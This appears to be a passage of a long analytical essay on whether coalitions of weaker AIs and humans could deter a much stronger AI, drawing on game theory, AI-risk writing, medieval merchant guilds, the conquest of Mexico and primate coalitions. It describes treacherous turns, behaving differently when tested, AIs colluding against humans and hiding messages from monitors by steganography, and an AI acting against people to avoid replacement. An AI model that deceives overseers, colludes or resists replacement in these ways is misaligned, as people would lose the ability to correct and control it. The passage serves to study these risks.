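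A hypothetical example shows how far this protects the weaker side. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100, a war would destroy 10, and the leader would have a 95 percent chance of winning, with the winner taking what was left. War is then worth 85.5 on average to the leader and 4.5 to everyone else. Both sides would do better with any peaceful division that gives the leader between 85.5 and 95.5, so Barnett is right that a bargain exists. But the others would get between 4.5 and 14.5 from it. If the leader were certain to win and war destroyed only 1, they would get no more than 1.

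Barnett's argument gives good reason to doubt that a strong AI would start a war, but much less reason to think it would leave others alone, because a victim that hands over its compute when resistance is hopeless also counts as having compromised. People may also be more of a nuisance to the leading AI than Barnett allows, since they can build a second AI to challenge it.

His argument faces another problem if the balance of strength keeps shifting. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) agree that people could make a deal with a useful AI that cannot yet overpower them. But they expect an AI bent on preserving itself to keep the deal only until it is able to take over. In their view, two countries that can destroy each other have a stable reason for peace until one finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty.

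Bengio and colleagues support this with comparisons from biology. A predator that hunts its prey to extinction starves, so the prey has some protection. An invasive species that lives in the same way as a native one doesn't need it and often displaces it. They think AI resembles the invader, because companies design it to do the work that people now do. They add that humans have wiped out many species without meaning to. The analogy has limits, since invading plants and animals can't sign contracts or be sued, but it does show why mutual benefit today is a poor guarantee if one side will stop benefiting.

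Bengio and colleagues also describe a case where deterrence could fail without a large lead. An AI that knows its developer will replace it with a new version might act against people even if it is not certain that its plan would work, because it is about to lose everything anyway and a sanction would add little to that loss.

They conclude that people should not build superintelligent agents unless they first find a way to make them safe, and they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. They support their claims about power with analogy and general reasoning, and do not estimate how large an imbalance has to be before deals break down.

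### How a lead defeats punishment

A stronger system can escape a sanction in several ways.

A system with a large lead can act before the others notice. An AI weaker than its opponents has a reason to hide its goals and behave well until it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. In his third Hinton Lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants to see (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The leading system can also keep the others unsure after it has begun to act. Christiano gives the example of a government that tries to shut down an AI while ordinary people cannot tell whether the AI has gone wrong or whether the government or a technology company is abusing AI. A coalition has trouble punishing anyone if its members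 cannot agree on who broke the rules.

A system with a large lead can disable its rivals before they punish it. Suppose ten rivals could each do 40 units of damage to a leader that stands to gain 100. Together they threaten 400. If the leader disables eight of them in a surprise attack, the remaining two threaten only 80, so even certain punishment would do less damage than the leader gains. The leader could also weaken the coalition by persuasion. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". Rivals that change sides are lost to the coalition, as destroyed ones are.

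The leader may also come to need nothing that the others can withhold. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI that wants to be certain nobody can switch it off has a reason to stop depending on people altogether. That would require robots good enough to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Until then, a boycott could hurt it if the boycott held. But they point out that an AI that still needed human labour could pay people or companies to do its work, secretly influence leaders or break into infrastructure. The coalition would have to stop nearly all of the AI's suppliers, because the AI would need only enough of them to get by.

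Methods of attack that the other systems cannot foresee are the hardest to assess. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict the result without predicting the moves, and the same may be true of people facing a superintelligence. A clever attacker can also look for the field where attack is easiest, while defenders have to cover every field. But people can appeal to unknown methods to justify almost any claim about what an AI could do, so these appeals deserve less weight than arguments that describe a specific method. A weapon that nobody has seen is also usually untested in battle, and a leader with a lot to lose might not risk everything on it.

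Most of these methods leave traces while the leader prepares. Robot factories take time to build, and break-ins sometimes fail. The coalition's best chance of punishing the leader may therefore come before the leader has done anything everyone would recognise as an attack.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano helped invent the method that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, founded the Alignment Research Center and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. People would then be in a position close to that of Hume's creatures.

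His second lecture, on 10 November, was about why such an attempt might succeed. A summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as the advantages he sees for AIs. He also explained why shutting the systems down would be harder than it sounds. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that four more years of progress like the progress since 2018 could bring billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He added that refusing to use such systems is also risky when other people, companies and countries are using them.

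He thinks it could happen sooner because AI may begin to speed up AI research. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports some of his evidence. On a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, AI systems did around 40 percent acceptably by the time of the lecture, up from under 2 percent a year earlier. He put the probability of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from one half two months before, though he had low confidence in the data.

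His estimates of the danger have changed quickly as well. In September he gave a 4 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae. In mid-November he told Patel that the risk of takeover in the coming year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He said in his first lecture that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers went ahead as fast as they could. He calls any such figure a subjective opinion and has no quantitative model behind it. The figures reflect how worried a well-informed researcher is, but they can't be used to work out how large a lead is too large.

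The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who broadly shares the alarm about AI takeover, lists some ways one might stop short in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). An AI that seized control of its own scoring system might be satisfied with a high score. It might decide that continuing was too risky, or people might notice the problem while they could still undo it. The second possibility is ordinary deterrence, which requires someone who can still hurt the AI.

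Christiano is mostly comparing AIs with human institutions, and he treats his billions of AI systems as the stronger side. Brin and Omohundro would look to some of those same systems for protection. The leader's strength depends heavily on whether the systems would side with people or with one another, and better hacking or faster thinking does not determine which side they would take.

### A leader that binds itself

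If nobody else can constrain the leader, perhaps it can commit to limits on its own conduct. Patell and Guest examine this idea for the United States, which they think might acquire very powerful AI well before other countries do. Other governments might then fear for their survival and attack while they still can. To prevent this, the United States could try to show that it would not use its AI to threaten their existence. The proposal concerns governments, but much of its logic applies to an AI.

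A public promise is the simplest method, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but an aggressive government could make the same promise. If it values the lost trust at 50 and domination at 1,000, it will wait until it is strong enough and then break its word. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem: penalties that look large today may look trivial once a country is vastly stronger. Countries also punish promise-breakers in later dealings, and after domination there may be none. A second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that the leader's intentions may change. A government may be sincere now and grow more aggressive once it could dominate others, or new people may come to power.

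They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival. Their more practical suggestions for restraint include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern AI models' behavior, and using hardware to rule out AIs with certain capabilities. They conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States alone will get the new powers, but easier if rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would get one or want to use it. The guarantee might also only need to last until rivals catch up.

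An AI leader might be able to bind itself more firmly than any government. If it can rewrite its own code so that it cannot back down from a threat, it might also be able to remove its ability to make threats. The weaker systems would have to check the result, though, and they may not understand the code of a system much cleverer than they are. They would also have to check that no unmodified copy was running elsewhere and that the leader's successors would carry the same restriction. It may be easier to check a physical arrangement, such as putting much of the leader's hardware in buildings that its rivals control. The rivals could then switch that hardware off, which would bring C back above G.

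The leader has most reason to accept such terms while the others can still hurt it, because later it can refuse. The weaker parties would need to ask early, when the danger looks remote, and one side has to act first. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once a system of inspection and punishment was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two sides never agreed on the order.

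## Which side the weaker AIs would take

The opening case assumes that the ten weaker systems would side with their human principals against the leader. Some might join the leader instead, which would hurt the coalition more than staying neutral would. When progress is fast, the coalition leads by 60 units of strength to 40, with each weaker system contributing 6. It would still lead if three members stayed neutral, but if just two joined the leader, it would fall behind by 48 to 52.

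Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects more than a few AIs to defect. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he writes that if humanity shared the world with 20 superintelligences that all had different goals, the natural outcome would be for the 20 to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. He argues that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people believe they are playing the agents against each other. If he is right, the AIs that Omohundro and Brin would rely on for protection would side with the superior AI against humanity.

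### Alliances that depend on reading code

In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs tiny machines and a second AI checks the designs for human supervisors. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. It doesn't need to know what the checker wants, but the checker has to understand the designer well enough to verify the commitment, and must base its decision on what it finds. Yudkowsky says a human-level mind could not do this, so people cannot join the deal.

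He also gives a version without the unusual decision theory. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its plans, and the checker can see that this system would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. Neither has to trust the other's promise, but the checker still needs a superhuman ability to understand an unfamiliar design.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) describes a stranger way that AIs could conspire, without ever communicating. It relies on logical decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. For example, two identical copies in separate rooms can each infer that the other will make the same decision, so both do better by cooperating. The essay argues that superintelligences would come to reason alike, because there is only one reality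 to reason about correctly. Each could then count on the others to join the conspiracy.

This argument is most convincing for copies of one model, which may count as a single agent anyway. Separate systems could agree about every fact and still be unsure how the others would treat them. But systems from different companies may be more alike than they seem. In the July 2025 discussion under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train AIs with similar methods and data. Text written by one AI can also end up in another's training data and make it behave like the AI that wrote the text.

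The 2023 essay describes another option for AIs that could write down their goals exactly. They could build a joint successor that pursues a weighted mix of those goals, then hand over all their resources to it. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 is a compromise of this kind between the leading American and Chinese AIs. According to the essay, each AI might try to tamper with the successor during construction, but superintelligences should manage at least as well as governments that negotiate treaties.

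A method for reading another AI's goals would also be extremely useful to people. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in the 2025 discussion that the AIs would have to hide the method from people. He thought superintelligences could probably do this, but AIs only somewhat more capable than humans might have serious difficulty hiding it for long.

Verified alliances also get harder as the leader pulls ahead, because the weaker systems may no longer understand its code. If the lead is so large that they can't punish the leader, they might also have no reason to trust its promises. They might still join it out of fear, or because they had no better offer.

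### Alliances by ordinary bargaining

Differences in goals do not determine which side an AI would take. A comment under *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that a standard economic model assumes people have entirely different aims, yet doesn't predict that they will go to war. By the same reasoning, AIs have a reason to trade with people, but also with one another.

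*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could form an alliance without reading each other's code or using unusual decision theory. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit the same population, and rival colonial powers have cooperated against the people they colonised. According to the essay, this happens because powerful parties can communicate faster and more fully with one another than with the weak. The powerful therefore get more chances to defend their interests, while the weaker party misses most of the negotiation.

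The essay imagines a tribe whose land attracts two hostile industrial nations. A clever tribe member offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is attractive, but the two nations talk to each other far more often than to the tribe. The first nation hints at the offer to win a small diplomatic advantage, which makes its rival suspicious and the trap less valuable. The rival then makes a counter-offer the tribe cannot match, and the two nations divide the land between them. An AI might similarly ignore a modest human reward if other AIs were offering it part of a galaxy.

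Human supervisors could try to stop the AIs from talking to each other. According to the essay, the AIs would get around this with steganography, hiding messages inside something that looks innocent, such as a slightly odd phrase in a report. People could assign another AI to look for these messages, but a message it found might persuade it to change sides.

This version requires much less of the AIs, but it also makes it less certain that they would leave people out. Opposing lawyers usually understand each other better than their clients do, yet they seldom conspire to take the clients' property, partly because courts and professional bodies would punish them. Colonial powers often fought one another, and some native peoples benefited. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Iroquois got trade and gifts from both Britain and France by keeping each unsure of their support.

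One reader of the essay objected that AIs with selfish goals would oppose each other as well as people. AIs that partly shared human goals could form a natural coalition around those goals, and the selfish ones might then form a rival alliance out of necessity, as the Axis powers did. This scenario requires developers to have at least partly succeeded in giving some AIs the goals they intended.

### Why an AI might inform on the others

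The discussion under Kokotajlo's post also covered whether people could break up an alliance of AIs by making a better offer. Lukas Finnveden wrote that if there were several misaligned superintelligences (ones with goals their developers did not intend) and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF was less sure, because one AI might prefer to use human resources to defeat two others, in return for perhaps 80 percent of everything, instead of splitting it three ways. If the three-way plot were certain to succeed and gave each AI a third, the AI should prefer the human offer if it had more than about a 42 percent chance of winning and getting its 80 percent.

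Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they could neither verify nor enforce it. The AI would betray them once they were no longer useful to it. If they asked it for tools to check its promises, it would give them tools that did not work. It could even exploit bugs in the software that people use to check mathematical proofs.

In another thread, Finnveden considered having different AIs run different military units, but worried that they might all be misaligned and collude. Tom Davidson asked why they would collude with one another rather than with some human group. A single faction that sided with people could report all the others, and people could openly offer it a deal.

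Informing could be tempting, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose five AIs are plotting a takeover worth 100, split equally, with a 50 percent chance of success if nobody informs. Each expects 10. People offer 15 to the first informer, and each AI thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they will deliver it, so informing is worth 12. Staying silent may be worth less than 10, because someone else could inform first. If each of the other four has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, silence is worth only about 6.6. But if the plot were certain to succeed and the others were certain to stay silent, silence would be worth 20, and the same reward would be too small. Copies of one model might all make the same choice, so their chances of informing would not be independent.

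Finnveden supported offering AIs deals but did not think deals would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were much smarter than humans, widely deployed and intent on gaining resources. He expected the AIs to find some way to communicate, as supposedly isolated OpenAI agents did during the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. He doubted that people would credibly offer a large share of all future resources. Once AIs were capable enough, people probably also couldn't judge which factions were misaligned or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge.

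Davidson answered that AIs would at best be as good at communicating with each other as with people, which is the opposite of the tribe story's premise. He also thought that people could make more credible promises, because they have legal institutions they are committed to upholding. AI conspirators would be lying and breaking the law to seize power, so they would have less reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after winning. An AI that valued each additional resource less than the last would also not need a large share of the future.

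Finnveden replied that the AIs would not have to rely on promises if they could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He thought there was less than a 50 percent chance that people would make the AIs a generous offer, even if one would work. Early AIs might fail to make useful deals, but developers would keep making AIs smarter until they could.

Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making deals, while humans might not. But only a few people would need to agree to a payment. Finnveden thought that a large bitcoin wallet might satisfy an AI with modest wants. A few people would find it much harder to give an AI legal rights that nobody was likely to reverse, or weapons it could use to punish a broken promise.

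They also disagreed about how well people could judge accusations. One proposed method is debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Finnveden expected debate to fail at some point because the judge might lack access to the decisive information, or the argument might be too complicated to follow. Davidson suggested that some evidence could be easy to understand, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Plotters could choose plans that were hard to explain, but this would limit their options.

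Deals that reward an AI for reporting a plot seem most promising when a government makes the offer, the AI wants little and the evidence is simple. The size of the leader's advantage also matters, because an informer needs to believe that people can still win and protect it. The leader can also bribe coalition members. Researchers have begun to test whether current models report one another, but these models are not choosing between a reward from humans and a share of the world.

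### Humans as the deciding party

Humans might be too weak to defeat either of two rival AIs and still decide which one wins. Suppose AI A has a strength of 50, AI B has 45 and humans have 10, perhaps from power stations, chip factories and legal authority. Humans alone would lose to either AI. But A and the humans together would beat B by 60 to 45, while B and the humans would beat A by 55 to 50.

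Game theorists use the Shapley value to measure the value of such a position. They imagine the parties joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and count how often each one turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In this example, any two parties can beat the third, so the second to join always makes the difference. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders. The humans therefore have a Shapley value of one third, the same as each AI, although they have less than a tenth of the total strength.

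That value does not guarantee them a third of the prize, because A and B can also form an alliance and leave the humans with nothing. If A and B agree to split 100 evenly, the humans can offer A 60 and keep 40, but B can then offer A 70. No division is stable, so the result depends on who can bargain fastest and make the most credible promises.

The position can also disappear quickly. If A's strength grows from 50 to 56 while the others stay the same, A can beat B and the humans together, even though it is only about 24 percent stronger than B. It then no longer matters whom the humans support. The Iroquois lost much of their bargaining power after France gave up its claims to mainland North America east of the Mississippi in 1763, because Britain no longer had to compete with France for their support.

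### The conquest of Mexico

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force with a moderate advantage can conquer much larger ones if it is good at strategy and diplomacy. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The numbers are uncertain, as the wide ranges show, and Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and based his summaries on Wikipedia.

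In *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1994), the historian Ross Hassig also gives the allies a central role. He argues that local peoples defeated other local peoples and that the Spaniards exploited the result. Spanish guns and horsemen could break an enemy line, but the Spaniards were too few to use the gap without local troops.

Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and the tribute the Aztecs demanded. Tlaxcala had remained independent, but the Aztecs surrounded it and restricted its supplies of salt and cotton. Its army fought Cortés in 1519 before its rulers decided to join him. In the city of Texcoco, a prince who had lost a dispute over the throne sided with the Spaniards against a faction the Aztecs supported.

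The local powers had a good opportunity to combine against the Spaniards. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan. He lost many of his men, and the survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala. According to Spanish chronicles, Aztec envoys then proposed an alliance against the foreigners. The Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl the Younger favoured it, but other Tlaxcalan leaders rejected it.

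Smallpox spread through central Mexico later that year. It killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac and many other people in the capital, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies. Barnett and others told Kokotajlo that he had underestimated disease, so he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that limit after reading three long history books, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. His case of Afonso de Albuquerque supports him, since Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with no help from plague or civil war. In Mexico, disease cannot explain why Tlaxcala first joined Cortés, because the alliance began before the epidemic, but disease probably made the final victory easier.

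The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala fared better than most. Charles Gibson's *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952) describes how it kept its own local government under the Spanish Crown, although it lost its independence and much of its population. A weaker AI might likewise join the leader despite expecting betrayal, if it thought people would treat it worse.

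The Spaniards were nearly destroyed in 1520, and a united Mexico could probably have defeated them. The conquest of Mexico is therefore better evidence that a much stronger side can divide its opponents than that it could defeat them even if they united.

The comparison also breaks down because the Aztecs had not created Tlaxcala and could not inspect or alter its rulers' minds. AI developers choose how to train their systems, can question many copies separately and can retrain any they catch plotting, so they have more influence over potential defectors than the Aztecs had. On the other hand, Cortés had to wait for ships to bring more soldiers, while an AI could copy itself as fast as it obtained hardware.

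Kokotajlo also imagines a conflict between two groups of humans, only one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to put down the rest.

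## Models of collective punishment against a stronger party

The rule that a leader holds back when p × C > G uses a single total, C, for the damage, but a coalition's members each inflict part of it. If k members each inflict s units of damage and every sanction is certain to take effect, coercion leaves the leader worse off when k × s exceeds its gain, G.

Suppose each of the ten weaker systems can do 2 units of damage to the leader, and the leader would gain 12 from coercion. Seven systems are enough to deter it because together they do 14 units of damage, while six would do 12 and the leader would break even. The coalition can therefore lose three members and still deter the leader, but that margin shrinks if the leader gets better at protecting itself. If each member can do only 1.2 units or less, all ten together do at most 12, which is not enough to deter the leader.

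The leader can also pay members to stay out of the punishment. If six accept 0.5 each, it pays 3, loses 8 to the other four and still gains 1. It needs at least six bribes to profit, and each further bribe costs 0.5 and saves 2, so bribing all ten would cost 5 and leave it with 7. Bribery stops working only if members hold out for more than 1.2 each, since ten bribes would then cost more than the leader gains. To deter the leader in this example, both the damage a member can do and the smallest bribe it would accept must exceed a tenth of the leader's gain. A larger coalition could succeed with members that do less damage and accept smaller bribes, though it would be harder to organise.

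### Why members leave the punishing to others

If the coalition deters the leader, every member benefits, even those that did nothing. Each would therefore prefer to leave the burden to the others, which economists call free riding.

Suppose each of the ten must decide in advance, without knowing the others' choices, whether to prepare a sanction. Preparing lowers a member's payoff by 1, and safety from the leader raises each member's payoff by 3. A member's preparation makes a difference only if exactly six others prepare, since seven are needed. If each of the other nine has an independent 70 percent chance of preparing, the chance of exactly six is about 27 percent. Preparing then adds only about 0.8 in expected safety, which is less than the 1 it takes away. The chance of exactly six never exceeds 28 percent, whatever probability the nine share, so a member that reasons this way does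 not prepare, and neither do the others.

An agreement that names seven members to carry out the sanction would solve this problem. Each would know that the sanction fails without it, and would give up 1 to secure 3. But the leader could then stop the sanction by bribing or disabling just one of them. If the agreement named an eighth member as a backup, each could again hope that the other seven would be enough.

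The threat may also be hard to believe because punishment comes after the damage. Once the leader has taken the compute, punishing it does the members some harm and may not bring the compute back. They still have reason to punish it if they expect more demands, since letting one seizure pass would weaken their next threat. They might also have bound themselves in advance to punish. If the leader needs to win only once, deterring future demands is no longer a reason to punish, because the members have nothing left to protect.

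A patient leader can instead disable members one at a time. It disables one system and assures the other nine that it wants nothing from them. They can still do 18 units of damage, but each has little stake in what happens to the disabled system. After the leader has disabled four, the remaining six can do only 12, and it no longer needs to reassure anyone. The coalition has to respond early, when the leader is harming only a few members and the others have the least reason to get involved.

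### Merchants who could not fight a king

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem when they traded abroad. A ruler might promise them safety to attract their business, then rob them or let his subjects do it. The merchants could rarely retaliate by force, because the city was far away and castles favoured the defender, but they could stop trading there. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds arose partly to make the threat of a boycott believable. Greif develops the model in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

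In the model, a city taxes trade and spends part of the revenue on protecting merchants. Trade grows with the number of merchants until extra ones add nothing. Suppose x merchants bring trade worth 100x − x² a year. Trade peaks at 2,500 with 50 merchants, an average of 50 each, but the fiftieth adds only 1. If the tax is 10 percent of trade and protection costs 4 percent, the city saves 2 this year by failing to protect one merchant and loses only 0.06 a year if he never returns. His boycott therefore barely hurts the city, especially when trade is at its peak. Even if his friends stay away too, the city loses little as long as few people hear about each case.

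A guild changes the calculation by calling out everyone. If all 50 merchants leave, the city loses 150 a year. Even if the guild discovers only one such case in fifty, the expected loss from cheating one merchant is 3 a year, which is more than the 2 saved. In general, the city keeps its promise if

c ≤ (τ − c) × δ / (1 − δ),

where τ is the tax rate and c is the cost of protection, both as shares of trade. The discount factor δ is how much the ruler values a coin next year compared with a coin today. With the numbers above, he stays honest if δ is at least 0.4.

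However, a boycott becomes harder to maintain as it succeeds. If only ten merchants still visit the city, the tenth adds 81 to its trade instead of almost nothing. The ruler has good reason to treat him well, so the merchant can believe an offer of special terms. According to Greif, guilds therefore needed power over their own members. They often controlled trade at home and could exclude anyone who broke ranks. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a ban on another town could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the rest.

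The history of Bruges fits this account. In 1280, German merchants joined most of the city's other foreign traders in moving their business to Aardenburg. Two years of negotiation produced a new agreement, but afterwards Bruges respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards while continuing to mistreat the Germans. The German merchants' office in Bruges could not punish traders in their home towns, so its threats had little effect.

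The German towns learned to enforce boycotts during a dispute with Norway in 1284. They cut off grain and beer, stationed ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers, and shut Bremen's merchants out of the German offices abroad when Bremen refused to take part. A chronicler recorded a famine that forced the Norwegians to make amends. Between 1307 and 1309, the Germans made Bruges honour its agreements without help from other foreigners. When the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, boycotted Bruges again in 1358, the city offered Cologne trading privileges to win it over. Cologne refused, and Bruges gave in two years later.

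These cases show that weaker parties can sometimes restrain a ruler they cannot fight, but not exactly how they do it. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, agree that guilds needed the power to restrict membership, but argue that they did not need to force members to obey a boycott. This matters in practice for a coalition of AIs because controlling who may join is easier than punishing a member that secretly keeps supplying the leader.

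Greif's model also suggests why a strong party might help weaker ones organise. A ruler gained from merchants' ability to punish him, because more of them would trust him and come to trade. A leading AI or company that wanted long-term partners might accept a coalition for the same reason. The coalition might still treat outsiders unfairly. Greif notes that after the Hansa had secured its members' rights, it crushed competing groups of traders.

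### Citizens whom a ruler can divide

A king who depends on his subjects is vulnerable if enough of them refuse to support him. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats restraining him as a coordination problem among citizens whose situations differ. They may disagree about which acts deserve resistance, and they struggle to agree without something to coordinate them.

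Suppose a king needs the support of at least one of two groups, A and B. He takes 3 from B and nothing from A. If both groups resist, he falls, but each group loses 1 by resisting. B has a strong reason to resist, while A would lose 1 to defend B. A gains from joining only if standing aside would raise its own chance of losing 3 later by more than one third. The king can keep that chance looking small by always taking from B.

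A constitution can help by listing acts that both groups will resist, whoever the victim is. Weingast argues that such limits last only if rulers find it in their interest to obey them. He applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II had used royal power against the Whigs while many Tories supported him, but James II turned on the Tories as well. In 1688 leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 set limits on later monarchs. William also brought a Dutch army, so English citizens did not restrain the king on their own.

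The pact among the ten weaker systems would similarly have to define in advance which threats are forbidden. Otherwise, a leader could test the pact with demands that only some members consider coercive, such as a high price for software that everyone needs.

Rulers can also divide people by threatening whoever proposes resistance. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) uses this threat to explain how rulers who steal from almost everyone stay in power. The ruler can heavily tax any group that proposes removing him and use the money to reward the group whose help the proposers need. Suppose removal would be worth 4 to each of two groups, A and B. If A proposes it, the ruler takes 10 from A and offers B 6 to remain loyal. B accepts because 6 is more than 4, so A never makes the proposal. B stays quiet for the same reason, and the ruler goes on robbing both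 without paying a bribe.

This is worse for the coalition than the earlier example because the leader no longer has to spend 3 on bribes. It only needs to make clear that it could pay them. An observer who saw no bribes and no defections might conclude that the members were loyal, when in fact fear of being the first to speak kept them from acting together. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the strategy to work better when rulers have outside income, such as foreign aid or natural resource revenue, and when their opponents think only about the short term. A leading AI with a lot of spare compute would have a similar advantage, provided the others trusted it to keep paying.

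### Which weaker males combine

Biologists have studied related problems among male primates, which compete for limited mating opportunities. *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males* (Pandit and van Schaik, 2003) examines alliances that spread these opportunities more evenly without changing anyone's rank. In the model, lower-ranking males receive smaller payoffs, and a coalition's value is the sum of its members' payoffs. The model predicts that middle- and low-ranking males will form most of these coalitions, usually with partners close to them in rank.

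Whether a coalition can beat the top male depends on his share of the total. Suppose that a male's payoff also measures his fighting strength and that each male takes 30 percent of what higher-ranked males leave. The top male gets 30 percent of the total, the next 21, then about 15, 10 and 7. The males ranked third to fifth have about 32 percent between them, enough to beat the top male. If each male instead takes half of what remains, the top one gets 50 percent and all the others together get slightly less, so no coalition can beat him.

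*A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males* (van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel, 2004) requires every member of a rank-changing coalition to gain from joining, so strength alone is not enough for one to form. In the model, the kinds of coalition that should evolve depend mainly on how far one male can monopolise the females. *How males form coalitions against group rivals* (2014) later compared the model with the behaviour of macaques.

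In many species, males in the same group rarely or never form coalitions, even though males benefit from them in other species. The comparative study *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* found that social and ecological conditions predict which species form these coalitions, but cognition does not. So weaker AIs may not combine even if they are clever enough to see the advantage. The primate models also assume that a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, but many weak fighters may not match one strong fighter in open conflict.

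### Harming and withholding

A leader can escape a boycott without becoming any harder to attack. But even members with no weapons can stop supplying it, and once the leader has wronged them, they may find it easier to carry out a threat to boycott than a threat to attack. A merchant who avoids a city that robbed him protects his next cargo, whereas attacking the city would put him in more danger.

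A boycott works only if the leader depends on what the members supply. Suppose trade with the ten systems is worth 30 to the leader, or 3 from each. If five members refuse to trade, the leader loses 15, which is more than the 12 it would gain from coercion. But if the leader builds its own chip factories and power stations until trade is worth only 10, even a boycott by all ten fails, because the leader loses at most 10.

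The stronger AI's vulnerability to a boycott therefore depends on the kind of lead it has as well as the size of that lead. An AI that is only slightly more skilled than the others might own everything it needs to keep running. It would then be less vulnerable than a far more skilled AI that buys its electricity from others.

Medieval merchants had some protections that weaker AIs might lack. A ruler could seize the goods in his city, but he could not usually reach the merchants' homes or force them to send more goods next year. A leading AI might be able to break into its rivals' computers wherever they were. It could also keep using the compute it seized, whereas a ruler could sell a stolen cargo of wool only once. In the opening case, the leader still needs something the victim owns, but it may be able to take it without the victim's future cooperation.

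### An economy in which the strong buy nothing from the weak

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy of AIs and humans in which some agents have no use for what others sell. Each agent divides its money in fixed proportions between its own products and those of others. It keeps what it spends on its own products and the rest goes to the sellers, so the total amount of money never changes. Each agent tries to maximise its long-run benefit per period, which is the money it ends up holding multiplied by the benefit it gets from each dollar spent.

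With two agents, buying from the other is worthwhile only if its products are at least twice as good per dollar as one's own, because an agent that buys ends up with half as much money to spend. If both spend everything on each other, each holds half the money on average. If one stops buying while the other continues, the one that stopped eventually holds all of it.

The more relevant result concerns a model with two powerful AIs and two less capable humans. Any buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human, so the AIs buy only from themselves. A human who bought from an AI would never earn the money back and would eventually run out. Cai and colleagues prove that the two groups do not trade in any equilibrium, meaning any situation where no agent would gain by changing only its own spending.

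The humans' refusal to buy protects their savings, but it is not a successful boycott, because it takes away nothing that the powerful AIs need. These AIs are useless to the humans, as the title suggests, but they keep all the benefits of their own products and of trade with each other. If the leader were in this position, the weaker systems could not deter it by refusing to trade.

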